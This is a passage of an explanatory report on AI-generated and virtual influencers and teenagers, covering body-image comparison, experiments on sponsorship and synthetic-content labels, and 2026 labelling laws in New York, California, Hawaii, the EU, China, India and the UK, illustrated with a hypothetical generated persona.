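2. She treats it as relevant to her own. This is easier if the model seems to be about her age and to live a life she could have.
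3. She compares, and finds that her own waist is thicker.
4. She explains the difference. If she blames her diet or a lack of effort, she feels that she has failed. If she remembers that software drew the waist, she has a reason to dismiss the comparison, but researchers in Vienna found that recognising an AI-generated influencer did not stop comparison.
5. She looks for a way to close the gap, such as eating less, exercising more or buying something.

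The last step links appearance to selling, because the picture makes the girl dissatisfied with her body and the caption offers a product. If the character says that the product gave it its body, this false testimonial gives her the wrong explanation at step 4. The same sequence applies to a boy who sees a generated muscular body and an advert for protein powder.

Marketing research has mostly ignored how virtual influencers affect viewers' feelings about their own appearance. Moji Barari and colleagues included attractiveness among the six outcomes they pooled, but it measured how appealing viewers found the influencer, not how they felt about themselves afterwards. Lou and Kim measured materialism, not body image. They cite survey research in which adolescents who compared themselves with media celebrities were more materialistic, and the more materialistic ones bought more compulsively.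 These correlations modestly support the idea that comparison leads to buying, but they concern possessions and real celebrities, so they don't show whether seeing a generated body makes a teenager dislike her own.

Lou and Kim also cite research in which parents' involvement made children less vulnerable to television's effects on self-esteem and body image. Parents can watch television with their children, but watching along is much harder when a teenager scrolls alone on a phone.

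### Generated bodies and edited photographs

Teenagers compared themselves with edited photographs of real people long before image models existed, so a single picture of a generated body probably adds little harm. A viewer who takes a generated woman for a real one is still reacting to a body she believes exists. On a seven-point scale, participants in the Ava experiment rated the altered photographs only about 0.6 points more artificial than the untouched ones, while they rated the cartoon more than two points more artificial. The supposedly computer-made woman was an edited photograph of a real one, which shows how little the two kinds of image can differ. The researchers argue that filters have already accustomed people to unreal pictures, so a wholly invented person is a small further step.

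Edited photographs of real influencers could even be worse than images of virtual ones in one respect, because followers can take a real influencer as proof that somebody looks roughly like that and tell themselves that they could too. Viewers who know that a character is invented have no such proof. In the Ava experiment, the real woman scored highest on a parasocial interaction scale that included felt similarity, so viewers may be more likely to measure themselves against a real person.

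The differences between generated personas and real influencers who edit their photos may matter more once a teenager sees hundreds of pictures instead of one. A real influencer may appear unedited in a friend's video or a live stream, but a generated persona has whatever body its operator describes, and there is no unedited version for anyone to find. It doesn't gain weight or have bad skin days. Cheap tools also let one operator test many bodies and keep the ones that get the most likes, which may favour exaggerated figures like those in the Instagram study by Lebrecht and colleagues.

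Any extra harm therefore probably comes more from how many edited or generated bodies appear in a feed, and how extreme they are, than from how software made each one. This is an inference that researchers could test by randomly assigning teenagers to feeds with unedited, edited or generated bodies, and asking how they feel about their own bodies before and after several weeks. The edited and generated bodies would need the same proportions to separate the effect of the technology from the effect of body shape.

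## What labels change in experiments

A label affects how a viewer judges a post only if the viewer notices it, understands it, remembers it while watching, and applies it to the post. Some viewers fail at each step, so even a clearly worded label can have very little effect on what people want to buy.

### A worked example

Van Reijmersdal, Rozendaal and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Disclosing Influencer Marketing in Videos*, measured most of these steps with 272 Dutch children aged 10 to 13. Each child watched a real video of about six minutes by popular YouTubers, sponsored by either the soft drink Fanta or the frozen-food brand Iglo. One group saw no label. A second saw a ten-second notice on a black screen before the video, which explained that the brand was paying the YouTuber. A third saw the same words for ten seconds just after the video started. An eye tracker built into the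 screen recorded where the children looked.

Children looked at the label for 5.3 seconds on average when it came before the video, but for only 2.2 seconds when it had to compete with the video. Those who looked longer were more likely to recognise the wording afterwards, and those who recognised it understood better that a brand had paid. The researchers' statistical model gives an estimate for each remaining step, comparing the label before the video with no label:

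1. Through attention and recognition, the label raised children's understanding that the video was sponsored by 0.79 points on a six-point scale.
2. For each extra point of understanding, children were 0.17 points more critical of the brand's presence in the video.
3. For each extra point of criticism, they liked the brand 0.70 points less.

Multiplying the three gives 0.79 × 0.17 × 0.70 ≈ 0.09, so the label would lower the children's average brand rating from 4.91 out of 6 to about 4.8. If one child who saw the label and one who did not were picked at random, the child who saw it would like the brand less about 52 times in 100.

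Even 0.09 may be too high. The researchers randomly assigned the labels, but not how critical or attentive the children were, so the later steps are only correlations. The model also includes a direct path from label to understanding, separate from attention and recognition. Its estimate was negative (−0.37) and not statistically significant, but if real, it would cancel almost half of the gain in step 1. In the raw data, children who saw the label before the video did not like the brands less than the other children did. In the paper's table of simple correlations, the link in step 3 has the opposite sign, perhaps because of a scoring error.

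The timing result is more reliable because the eye tracker measured attention directly. A label shown alone on the screen gets more than twice as much attention as one shown over a moving picture.

### Children who remember the label

In *Disclosing Influencer Marketing on YouTube to Children* (Boerman and van Reijmersdal, 2020), 112 Dutch children aged 8 to 12 watched a three-and-a-half-minute video of Enzo Knol, a YouTuber with more than two million followers, cooking fish fingers. About half of them first saw ten seconds of white text on a black screen about the brand paying him. Only 28 of the 58 children who saw the text could say roughly what it was about. The researchers compared those 28 with the children who saw the text but could not recall it, and with those who saw no text. All outcomes except brand memory were scored from 1 to 6.

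| | No label | Label not recalled | Label recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the video as advertising | 3.55 | 4.08 | 5.13 |
| Understood that it was meant to sell | 2.66 | 2.94 | 3.92 |
| Remembered the brand | 56% | 67% | 93% |
| Liked the brand | 4.45 | 4.30 | 4.46 |
| Wanted fish fingers for dinner | 3.54 | 3.23 | 3.39 |

Children who recalled the label understood the video's purpose much better. But they liked the brand as much as other children did, and their appetite for fish fingers was not reliably lower. They were also much more likely to remember the brand, which benefits the advertiser.

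Whether a child recalled the label was not random. Children who pay attention or already know a lot about advertising probably remember labels better, and would also recognise an advert better without one. It is fairer to compare everyone who was shown the label with everyone who was not. The label still helped in that comparison, but averaging the two label groups in the table gives a gain of about one point in recognising the advertising, instead of 1.6.

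Boerman and van Reijmersdal emphasise that the label reduced children's desire for the product by making them understand that the video was meant to sell. Their model estimates this reduction at 0.70 points. But it also estimates that the label increased desire by 0.51 points by making children understand that the video was meant to make them like the brand, though this increase narrowly missed statistical significance. The two effects nearly cancel out, so the total effect on desire was too small to distinguish from zero.

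The experiment also tested whether attachment to the YouTuber made a difference, using questions such as whether the children wanted to be like him and whether they would be sorry if he stopped making videos. Among weakly attached children who recalled the label, understanding that the video was meant to sell lowered their liking of the brand by about 0.99 points. The reduction was 0.63 points for moderately attached children and only 0.06 for strongly attached ones, although they also understood that he was selling something.

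This finding is the most worrying one for personas, because operators build them to attract loyal followers. But the evidence is fairly weak. The confidence interval for the difference only just excluded zero, and attachment did not affect how much children wanted the product. About 60% of the children never or almost never watched this YouTuber, so the experiment included few fans. No one has tested whether a child's bond with a virtual influencer has the same effect.

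Not every experiment has found that labels help children recognise advertising. In *Testing the Effectiveness of a Disclosure in Activating Children’s Advertising Literacy* (2020), a label before a video did not make participants aged 7 to 16 think more about advertising. The researchers measured this with a questionnaire. They also used an indirect task, because asking a child directly about advertising can make the child think of it. They suspect the brand was so prominent in the video that the children didn't need a label.

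### Pictograms and an awareness campaign

A small picture could work better than a sentence, because viewers can take it in quickly and younger children don't have to read it. The Netherlands already has a well-known set of such symbols, Kijkwijzer, which warns about violence, bad language and other content. *The development and testing of a pictogram signaling advertising in online videos* describes an attempt to add one for advertising.

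The researchers involved minors from the start, through a design contest, a workshop with two children and two teenagers, and a survey of 248 minors aged 8 to 18. The 16- to 18-year-olds preferred a megaphone with "#AD", while younger participants leaned towards a drawing of an influencer showing a product with a price tag. Although 85% said they were familiar with advertising inside online videos, only a third of those who tried to give an example gave a clearly correct one.

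*The development and testing of a pictogram signaling advertising in online videos* (2023) reports an experiment with 656 minors aged 8 to 18. Each watched one of three sponsored videos, with one of three pictograms or none. The pictogram appeared in the top right corner for ten seconds and took up about a fifth of the screen's height. In every age group, none of the pictograms improved recognition of advertising or understanding of its purpose, and none made participants more sceptical.

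Hardly any participants had noticed the pictograms. When later shown a set of them, 24% of those who had seen the plain "#AD" symbol recognised it, compared with 8.5% for the megaphone and 4% for the drawing of an influencer. The overall figure of 9.1% seems to include participants who had seen no pictogram, and it was about 12% among those who had seen one.

Suppose the pictogram added 1.6 points for each child who noticed it, as much as the text label did in the fish finger experiment. If 12% notice it, the group average rises by 0.12 × 1.6 ≈ 0.19 points, a difference that an experiment of this size could easily miss. The null result is therefore much better evidence that minors overlook small symbols than that the symbols have no effect on those who see them.

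Participants also scored high without any pictogram, which left little room for improvement. The average score for recognising advertising was 4.9 out of 6. Participants were told to watch the video and then asked directly whether it contained advertising, neither of which happens when a child scrolls through a feed.

The same researchers then tested whether an explanation would help. In *Can an Awareness Campaign Boost the Effectiveness of Influencer Marketing Disclosures* (Boerman, van Reijmersdal and Rozendaal, 2023), 623 minors aged 8 to 18 watched a one-minute animation that either introduced the new pictogram or explained why a foot falls asleep. They then watched an unsponsored video and a sponsored one, with or without a pictogram.

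Of those who had seen the campaign, 92% could pick the pictogram's meaning from a list, compared with 84% of those who had not. The campaign therefore improved understanding, where minors needed the least help. It did not reliably improve noticing. Of the participants who saw a pictogram, 15% recognised it after the campaign and 12% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Nor did the campaign improve scores for recognising or understanding advertising. Participants who had seen it were more likely to mention advertising when asked what they had been thinking about during the video (13% compared with 3%), possibly because the animation had just raised the subject.

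One result went in the wrong direction, with minors who saw the drawing of an influencer less sceptical of the advertising than those who saw no pictogram, by 0.34 points on a six-point scale. Boerman and colleagues suggest that young viewers appreciate openness about sponsorship, in which case a label could make an advert more persuasive. But only 9% of this group recognised the drawing afterwards. If it had affected only those participants, they would have had to become almost four points less sceptical on average, which is hard to believe. Either many participants took in the drawing without remembering it, or the result is due to chance.

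### Synthetic labels

*Disclosures and literacy as determinants of AI-influencer recognition and well-being*, a University of Vienna study, tested whether labeling content as synthetic protects viewers from comparing themselves with generated bodies. Its participants were emerging adults, usually defined as people from 18 to their mid or late twenties.

*Disclosures and literacy as determinants of AI-influencer recognition and well-being* (2026) used a 2 × 2 design to test a label on AI-generated influencers and a short lesson about them. Participants got the label, the lesson, both or neither, which makes it possible to measure the effect of each separately.

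Both labels helped participants recognise that the influencers were AI-generated. But participants who recognised this still compared themselves with the influencers, and the comparison was associated with lower well-being. People seem to compare themselves before they remember that the body is generated, or in spite of knowing it. The experiment does not show whether teenagers, who may be less practised at dismissing such images, react the same way.

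The Vienna experiment compared a label with no label, while *Disclosing the virtual nature of virtual influencers* (2025), an Amsterdam paper, compared a prominent label with a subtle one. In its first experiment, 245 American women aged 18 to 34 who used Instagram saw a virtual influencer with a prominent label, one with a subtle label, or a human influencer. Participants found the prominently labelled virtual influencer less credible than the other two, and lower credibility went with a less favourable view of the brand and less interest in buying. A second experiment with 429 women found that it made no difference whether the product was digital.

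The subtle label damaged credibility less, and comparisons between the virtual influencer with this label and the human influencer gave mixed results. The likely explanation is that fewer participants noticed the label. The experiments did not include an unlabeled virtual influencer, so they cannot show how much effect the subtle label had. The paper recommends weighing transparency against persuasion, but an operator paid to persuade has a reason to choose the subtle label.

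People also behave differently when they see a synthetic label, at least in the short term. *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* reports a field experiment with more than 1.8 million consumers. Disclosing that a virtual influencer was AI reduced link clicks and the number of people who watched the first three seconds of a video. The reduction was largest for the most realistic characters. Because fewer people watched even three seconds, many must have noticed the label almost immediately.

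A follow-up online experiment suggested that the label put people off because it contradicted what they expected to see. Among people who had already interacted with virtual influencers, the effect reversed, and labelled realistic characters drew more engagement than less human-like ones. If this also holds for younger viewers, a synthetic label would do least to deter teenagers who already follow such characters. Its effect on everyone else may fade as virtual influencers become more common.

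Carney, Riveros and Tully (2025) studied how labels for AI-generated content affect parasocial connection. They analysed engagement on TikTok after the platform introduced such labels, and ran six preregistered experiments. The labels reduced engagement, mainly because viewers thought the creator had made less effort and so felt less connected. Signs of greater effort reduced this effect, so an operator could label a persona honestly and win back affection with a video of its designers at work.

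When people learn that an influencer is artificial also seems to matter. *The AI disclosure effect* (2025), a student thesis, tested 364 members of Gen Z in the United States, most of whom were probably adults. Participants rated an influencer, learned that it was artificial, and rated it again. Their trust in it, their view of its expertise and their willingness to engage with it all fell. Answering the same questions twice may have exaggerated the drop, because participants could guess what the researcher expected. Still, the result fits with the focus groups run by Mouritzen and colleagues, in which adolescents felt betrayed by unlabelled personas.

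The closest evidence on teenagers concerns retouched photographs of real influencers. Meda Mucundorfeanu and Delia Balaban of Babeș-Bolyai University in Romania studied how 148 adolescents aged 15 to 18 responded to influencers' sponsored posts. According to a press release from EIN Presswire (2026), warning labels did not always help the teenagers spot the retouching, but those who suspected manipulation trusted the brand less. Suspicion is a crude defence because teenagers can also suspect unedited pictures. Still, advertisers who hide editing can lose trust.

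### Lessons instead of labels

Unlike a label, which helps with one post, a lesson could help with every post a viewer sees afterwards, including unlabelled ones. In the Vienna experiment on AI-generated influencers, both the lesson and the label raised recognition. Participants who felt they knew more about the subject after the lesson also reported higher well-being. Understanding what they were looking at may have made them feel better, but people who are confident in general may also rate both their knowledge and their well-being higher.

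One known weakness of lessons is that their effects wear off. In another University of Vienna experiment, participants aged 18 to 25 watched realistic TikTok videos in which influencers gave misleading health advice. A lesson made them much less likely to fall for outright misinformation, but the benefit shrank over time. The lesson helped only a little against messages that overgeneralised from something true, and that benefit did not last.

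The second weakness is that skill at spotting one kind of deception may not carry over to another. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) cites earlier research in which digital literacy lessons made people better at spotting misinformation in text. A photograph of an invented person is a different problem, because the caption may contain no false claim to check. Lessons that teach children to look for visual glitches would also need regular updates as image models improve.

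### Automation notices

Participants in these experiments saw a label once, on a post or video they watched for a few minutes at most, whereas an AI character may exchange messages with the same teenager every evening for months. None of the experiments put a notice inside a conversation or measured a minor's attachment before and after a reminder that a machine was writing. It is largely unknown whether such reminders reduce attachment or trust.

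The other findings give reason to expect that labels will change little. In the fish finger experiment, children strongly attached to the YouTuber did not turn against the brand when they understood his motive. In Park's study of Instagram comments, followers expressed affection for personas that they knew were artificial. Michigan State University's *Why consumers connect with AI influencers* says that consumers can form social connections with AI influencers and find their recommendations meaningful. A teenager can therefore believe a label that reads "I am an AI" and still feel as close to the character as before.

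The TikTok results suggest the opposite. If viewers feel less connected to a creator who seems to have made little effort, they may also feel less connected to a character whose replies require no human effort. But a character that remembers earlier conversations can seem attentive, which may offset the effect of the notice, as signs of effort did in those experiments.

The timing of an automation notice could matter more in a chat than in a video. The thesis on Gen Z suggests that people react badly when they learn late that an influencer is artificial, so the safest time to show the notice is probably before the first message. Repeating it later could help a user who has forgotten that the character is artificial, but it could also hurt a lonely fifteen-year-old who has just confided something painful and reads the reminder as a rejection.

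Researchers can't easily test the effect of AI labels by withholding them, because deceiving minors about who is writing to them would be hard to justify. They could instead compare a label shown at the start with regular reminders, and ask participants after several weeks how attached they feel and whether they still confide in people. They should also record what participants were talking about when a reminder appeared, since a single average could hide harm to the few who were in distress.

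### The case for and against relying on labels

The objection to relying on labels is that they fail in different ways for different viewers. Most minors overlook a small symbol. Those who notice a label understand the advertising better but may want the product just as much. Attachment to the influencer may also cancel part of the label's remaining effect. Young adults who know that an influencer is AI-generated still compare themselves with it.

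A label saying that a character is artificial also doesn't remove its false testimonials, and a nine-year-old still has to work out that they can't be true. Operators have a commercial reason to use the least noticeable label the rules allow. Boerman and colleagues conclude that protecting minors can't depend on labels alone, and that teachers, brands and creators share the responsibility.

Defenders of labels can answer that the main purpose of labels was never to reduce sales. Labels let teenagers decide whether they like a brand knowing that it paid for the video, instead of being misled. Van Reijmersdal and colleagues recommend labels as fair communication, even though a label may reduce goodwill toward the advertiser. On this view, the betrayed adolescents had a legitimate complaint whether or not a label would have changed what they bought.

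Labels may also teach children to recognise advertising over the years, an effect that a single experiment cannot detect. Participants in the awareness campaign experiment could already tell sponsored videos from unsponsored ones, with average scores for recognising advertising of 4.55 out of 6 for the former and 2.47 for the latter. Boerman and colleagues warn against concluding that labels are therefore unnecessary, because minors may have learned to recognise advertising from labels they had seen before. If so, an experiment that compares a video with and without a label will underestimate the effect of labels, because both groups have already learned from earlier ones.

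The strongest practical argument for labels is that they make enforcement easier. If labels are required, a regulator only has to check that a post has one and that it meets the size and timing rules, rather than argue about what viewers believed to show that the post misled them. A label that software can read is useful even if no child notices it, because platforms can keep labelled personas out of children's feeds and parents can filter them out. This depends on operators applying the label, and those who most want to deceive viewers are the least likely to do so.

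## Laws that require a label

Advertising law requires both human and virtual influencers to disclose payment. Newer rules in New York, California, the European Union and China apply when software creates the images or text. These newer rules differ in who must give notice and what notice they must give, so a post that is legal in one place can be illegal in another.

To compare them, suppose an agency uses an image model to create Nia, a photorealistic 22-year-old who lifts weights. Nothing on the account reveals that Nia is generated, and many of the followers are teenagers. In one week the account produces:

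- a paid advert, in which Nia holds a tub of protein powder above the caption "Three months on this and look at my arms"
- an unpaid post of Nia in a gym at sunrise, with no product in sight
- an automated reply to a fifteen-year-old who has asked in a private message how to get arms like that, in which a language model tells her to be patient and that Nia is proud of her

### Endorsers who do not exist

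The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Its Endorsement Guides explain how the ban applies to recommendations. The 2023 revision defines an endorser as a party that is, or appears to be, an individual, group or institution, so the agency behind Nia cannot argue that nobody made the endorsement.

The advertiser must make sure the post discloses any connection with the endorser, such as a fee, that viewers would not expect and that could change how they judge the recommendation. The disclosure must be hard to miss and easy to understand. A clear "#ad" at the start of the caption would normally be enough. The FTC can also pursue the influencer and any agency in between. Nia cannot pay a penalty, so the operator would have to answer for the influencer's part. The Guides contain no general requirement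 to label a persona as synthetic.

The rest of the caption is a bigger problem, because the Guides let an advert present an endorser as a user of the product only if the endorser really uses it, and Nia has never drunk a protein shake. Protzmann (2026), an attorney at the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body, argues in *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law* that an "AI-generated" label would not fix this, since a label can clarify a claim but cannot make a false one true. The brand would have to drop the testimonial and write something like "20 grams of protein per scoop".

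The Guides are the FTC's interpretation of the law and carry no penalties of their own. A separate FTC rule, in force since October 2024, bans fake reviews and testimonials, including those by people who do not exist or who never used the product. The FTC can seek more than $50,000 per violation. A company is liable for a fake testimonial it writes itself, and for one it buys if it knew or should have known that it was fake. The rule covers the AI-generated "satisfied customers" that the Guardian found in brands' social media adverts. It probably covers Nia's caption too, although the brand could argue that viewers see an influencer's paid post as advertising and not as a customer's own account.

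Neither the Guides nor the rule covers the gym picture, because nobody paid for it and it doesn't recommend anything. They don't cover the reply either, unless the language model mentions the powder, which makes the reply a paid endorsement that needs its own disclosure. An agency that doesn't approve individual replies can't know in advance which will be adverts, so it would have to block the model from naming sponsors or add a sponsorship label to the whole chat.

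An older California law bans bots that mislead people about being artificial in order to sell them something. It defines a bot as an account where a machine does all or nearly all of the posting. People plan Nia's posts, so the agency could argue that her account is not a bot.

### New York

New York's law requiring advertisements to disclose synthetic performers took effect on 9 June 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements*, a synthetic performer is a digital figure, made with generative AI or another software algorithm, that is intended to look like a human performance but is not recognizable as any real performer. A realistic character built by hand in 3D, such as Rozy, can therefore count, but a cartoon rabbit such as Guggimon would not, because it doesn't look like a human performer.

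New York's synthetic performer disclosure law covers anyone who produces or creates an advert for a product or service they sell. If they have actual knowledge that the advert contains a synthetic performer, they must conspicuously disclose this in the advert. This applies even if the advert is otherwise truthful, according to Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026). Crowell's *Synthetic Performers, Real Consequences* (2026) advises that the law applies to any company whose adverts reach consumers in New York, wherever the company has its headquarters.

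The state can fine an advertiser $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. These sums are trivial to a large brand, but the first fine would roughly match what The Clueless charges for one advert.

Nia's advert needs a synthetic label if New Yorkers see it, and the powder company is the obvious party to add one. The company could argue that the agency produced the advert. The agency could argue that it doesn't sell powder and that the law covers businesses advertising what they sell. A court would probably treat an advert that the company ordered and approved as the company's own.

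The "actual knowledge" condition gives advertisers a stronger defence. A brand that hires Nia by email and never asks whether she is real may not know that she is synthetic. Cooley advises companies to use contracts that require agencies and AI vendors to identify synthetic performers in advance, but a brand that does this is less protected by the condition than one that never asks.

The law does not define "conspicuous". An advertiser might consider a small grey "AI" in a corner sufficient, though minors in the Dutch pictogram experiment mostly overlooked much larger symbols.

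Audio adverts and adverts that use AI only to translate a human performer's words are exempt. An advert for a film, video game or other expressive work is also exempt if the character appears in the same way in the work. Media companies that merely carry the advert are not liable.

Nia's gym picture and automated reply probably need no label in New York, because neither advertises a product. The gym picture is slightly less clear-cut, because a popular persona also advertises the agency that made it, as Aitana López does for The Clueless. But regulators would have to interpret the law very broadly to require a label on that ground.

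Consumers cannot sue under the law. In its analysis, *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law*, the law firm McDermott expects the state attorney general or another state authority to enforce it. The attorney general's office is already receiving complaints from the public, according to the trade site Net Influencer, which cites Bloomberg Law. The site reports no fines. Samantha Rothaus, an advertising lawyer quoted in Net Influencer's article, notes that the law does not specify whether a partial body shot or a crowd in the background needs a label. Some of this uncertainty may only end when the office acts on one of these complaints.

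### California

Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) confirms in an October update that Governor Gavin Newsom has signed California's version, Senate Bill 1050. The bill became Chapter 246 of the state's 2026 statutes on 16 September (CalMatters, *SB 1050*, 2026). A California statute signed in September normally takes effect on 1 January unless it sets its own date, so the duty will probably begin for advertisers on 1 January 2027.

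The duty falls on a person who creates an advert and causes an advertising medium to publish it. It applies only when the synthetic performer appears "prominently". According to Jablon and Malouf (2026), in *New York Started It. California Looks To Be Next*, this means the performer is in the foreground demonstrating or illustrating the product, narrates the advert, or delivers the commercial message. Acceptable wording includes "this performance features a synthetic performer" and "no human performer is depicted". The second is easier for children because it does not require them to know what "synthetic" means.

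California's definition of a performer, unlike New York's, covers only figures made at least partly with generative AI. A character built and rendered entirely with conventional 3D tools falls outside the law even if it looks perfectly real, so Sidus could run a Rozy advert in Los Angeles without the label it would need in New York. However, California's definition includes voices, so an AI narrator on a podcast advert needs a disclosure there but not in New York.

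The words "realistic impression" were added late. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in June covered any "human-like" digital figure that gave the impression of a human performance. Noonoouri, the German model who looks like a doll, could arguably have fallen under that wording but probably doesn't fall under the final one.

An advertiser that leaves out the label breaks California's false advertising law. Breaking that law is a misdemeanour, and public prosecutors can seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs can sue under the state's unfair competition law, but they have to show that they lost money or property. They can recover what they paid and obtain an order to stop the advert, but they cannot get damages. A publisher or platform becomes responsible only after being served with a court order against the advert.

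Once the law applies, Nia's advert will need a label because Nia is in the foreground with the product, but the unpaid gym picture will not. California also changed its AI Transparency Act in 2026 through Senate Bill 1000, which focuses on disclosures embedded in AI-generated files. Frankfurt Kurnit says the bill also removes the threshold of a million monthly users, so it covers smaller image generators. Nia's gym picture could therefore carry a mark hidden from followers. Other new California laws cover customer service bots and companion chatbots.

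### Hawaii

Several sources are probably mistaken in listing Hawaii as the second state with a synthetic performer law. The law firm Kelley Drye's note *Hawaii Enacts a "Synthetic Performer" Law* describes a statute "virtually identical" to New York's but does not give its number. Net Influencer repeats the claim.

House Bill 2137 contained such a duty for most of its passage. The conference committee that settled the two chambers' differences removed both the disclosure requirement for synthetic performers and the penalties for breaking it, according to the Hawaii Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep. No. 65-26* (2026). The governor signed the amended bill on 14 July 2026 as Act 247, and the final text, the Hawaii Legislature's *A Bill for an Act Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers only imitations of real people. Unless Hawaii put the duty into another act, Kelley Drye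 described a version that never became law.

Act 247 can still affect a persona. It bans knowingly publishing a realistic AI imitation of an identifiable individual in an advert without consent, and the person imitated can claim up to $25,000 per advert or their actual losses. If the agency had trained its image model on one real athlete's photographs and Nia looked like her, the athlete could sue, but the teenagers who mistook Nia for a real person could not.

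### The European Union

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which every member state has written into its own law, bans businesses from hiding the commercial purpose of a message. It applies to the powder company and the agency because both act for business reasons. The advert therefore needs a clear sponsorship label in every EU country, and national authorities set the penalties. The directive also bans adverts that directly urge children to buy something, so "Get yours today!" under a picture aimed at thirteen-year-olds would be illegal even with a clear label.

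Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires synthetic labels and automation notices. It has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus (Regulation 2026/1744), which postponed other parts of the Act, entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It gave image, video, audio and text generators already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output under Article 50, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. That grace period ended this week.

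Article 50 divides the work between providers, who supply an AI system, and deployers, who use one professionally. Three of its duties matter for Nia:

1. The provider of an image generator must mark every output in a form that software can read, so that others can detect it as artificial.
2. A deployer that uses AI to make or alter a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial.
3. The provider of a system that talks with people must design it so that they learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

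The provider's mark applies to both the advert and the gym picture, whether or not the post is paid for. Because the mark is invisible, it helps a teenager only if a platform reads it and shows a notice.

Whether the agency must add a visible label depends on the meaning of "deepfake". The Act defines one as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. On a narrow reading, the agency does not have to add a visible label because Nia does not resemble any existing person. On a broad reading, a picture of Nia in a real gym, holding a tub of a real product, is a deepfake because it resembles existing places and objects and falsely appears authentic.

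The broad reading fits the rule's purpose better, because a viewer who takes Nia for a real woman makes the mistake the rule is meant to prevent. The narrow reading has some support in ordinary usage, since most people think of a deepfake as a fake of a real person. Under that reading, the agency could avoid showing European teenagers a visible label by putting Nia in an invented gym instead of a real one.

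An operator might also claim the lighter treatment that Article 50 gives to evidently creative or fictional works, which still need a disclosure, but one that does not spoil the work. Lil Miquela's staged "hack" might qualify. Nia would have trouble qualifying, because a photorealistic woman in a gym is not evidently fictional.

The automated reply is the clearest case of the three. A reasonably attentive person would not find it obvious that a machine is answering for a fitness influencer, so the system must disclose this to the fifteen-year-old by the first exchange. Even if Nia's profile said she was virtual, a follower could still think a person was replying, because staff write the replies for many virtual influencers. If the agency built the chat feature on another company's language model and runs it under its own name, the agency may itself be the provider responsible for this disclosure.

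The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Independent experts drew it up (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). Providers that sign it agree to combine digitally signed metadata with imperceptible watermarks, according to a summary by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The watermark is embedded in the pixels, so it can remain when a screenshot removes the metadata. The code helps companies show that they comply with the rules on marks and deepfake labels, but it does not cover the duty to tell people that they are talking with AI.

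Companies that break Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so an agency with a turnover of €500,000 would risk at most €15,000.

In September 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on influencers. The resolution is a political request to the Commission and the member states, so it does not bind operators. The Digital Fairness Act, a separate project to update consumer law, could turn some of those requests into legal duties.

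### China

China has the broadest labelling rules. The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, apply to AI services, users and platforms. Services must add a visible label where the content they generate could confuse the public, and must put an implicit label in the file's metadata. Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it. Platforms must check the metadata and add their own notice. If the metadata is missing but there are other signs of AI generation, they must mark the post as suspected AI content.

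On a Chinese platform, Nia's gym picture and the advert both need a visible label, even though nobody paid for the picture. China's Advertising Law also requires online adverts to be recognisable as adverts. An automated reply needs a notice too, usually in or around the chat window. The Measures set no fines of their own, and regulators punish violations under other laws.

The same Advertising Law forbids endorsers from recommending products they have not used. Applied to Nia, this would rule out every powder endorsement. But the law defines an endorser as a person or an organisation, and a generated character is neither, so regulators would have to treat the operator or the brand as the speaker.

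In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on digital virtual humans for public comment. The draft would require a "digital human" label to stay on screen continuously, so a teenager who joined a live stream halfway through would still see it. It would also prohibit services from offering minors virtual intimate relationships. The draft has no force until the regulator issues a final version, and its wording could change. Separate Chinese measures cover AI that imitates human companionship.

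### India and the United Kingdom

The Advertising Standards Council of India, an industry body, has had a rule for virtual influencers since June 2021. Its influencer guidelines require a sponsorship label on every paid post, and a virtual influencer must also tell consumers, upfront and prominently, that they are not interacting with a real human being. This notice discloses that the character has no human body, but readers could easily assume it also applies to the replies. If a copywriter answers the messages, that part would be false.

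Nia's advert would need both labels in India. The code is about advertising, so it has little bearing on the gym picture. The council can ask for changes and publicise refusals, but it cannot fine anyone. Under the Consumer Protection Act of 2019, a government body, the Central Consumer Protection Authority, can fine advertisers and endorsers up to one million rupees for a misleading advert and up to five million for repeat offences. Its guidance on endorsements explicitly mentions virtual influencers.

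The United Kingdom has no rule requiring a synthetic label on adverts or other posts. The advertising industry's code requires adverts to be obviously identifiable, so Nia's advert needs "#ad". Advertisers must also hold evidence that a testimonial is genuine, which is impossible for Nia's caption. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. The caption is risky, but the agency could replace it with a true sentence about the powder and publish the advert with only "#ad". A British teenager would know the post was an advert but still believe Nia was real, unless the platform's own rules led the agency to switch on a label.

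### Which facts each rule reveals

The table sorts the rules by the three facts that a viewer may not know.

| Rule | A sponsor paid | The person does not exist | A machine writes the replies | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Endorsement Guides | Yes | No | No | In force |
| New York synthetic performer law | No | Yes, in adverts | No | In force since 9 June 2026 |
| California SB 1050 | No | Yes, if prominent in an advert | No | Signed, expected to apply from 1 January 2027 |
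| Hawaii Act 247 | No | No | No | In force since 14 July 2026 |
| EU consumer law | Yes | No | No | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | No | Hidden mark, with a visible label for deepfakes | Yes, unless obvious | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| China's labelling measures | No | Yes | Yes | In force since 1 September 2025 |
| China's digital human measures | No | Yes, continuously | Not the main aim | Draft of April 2026 |
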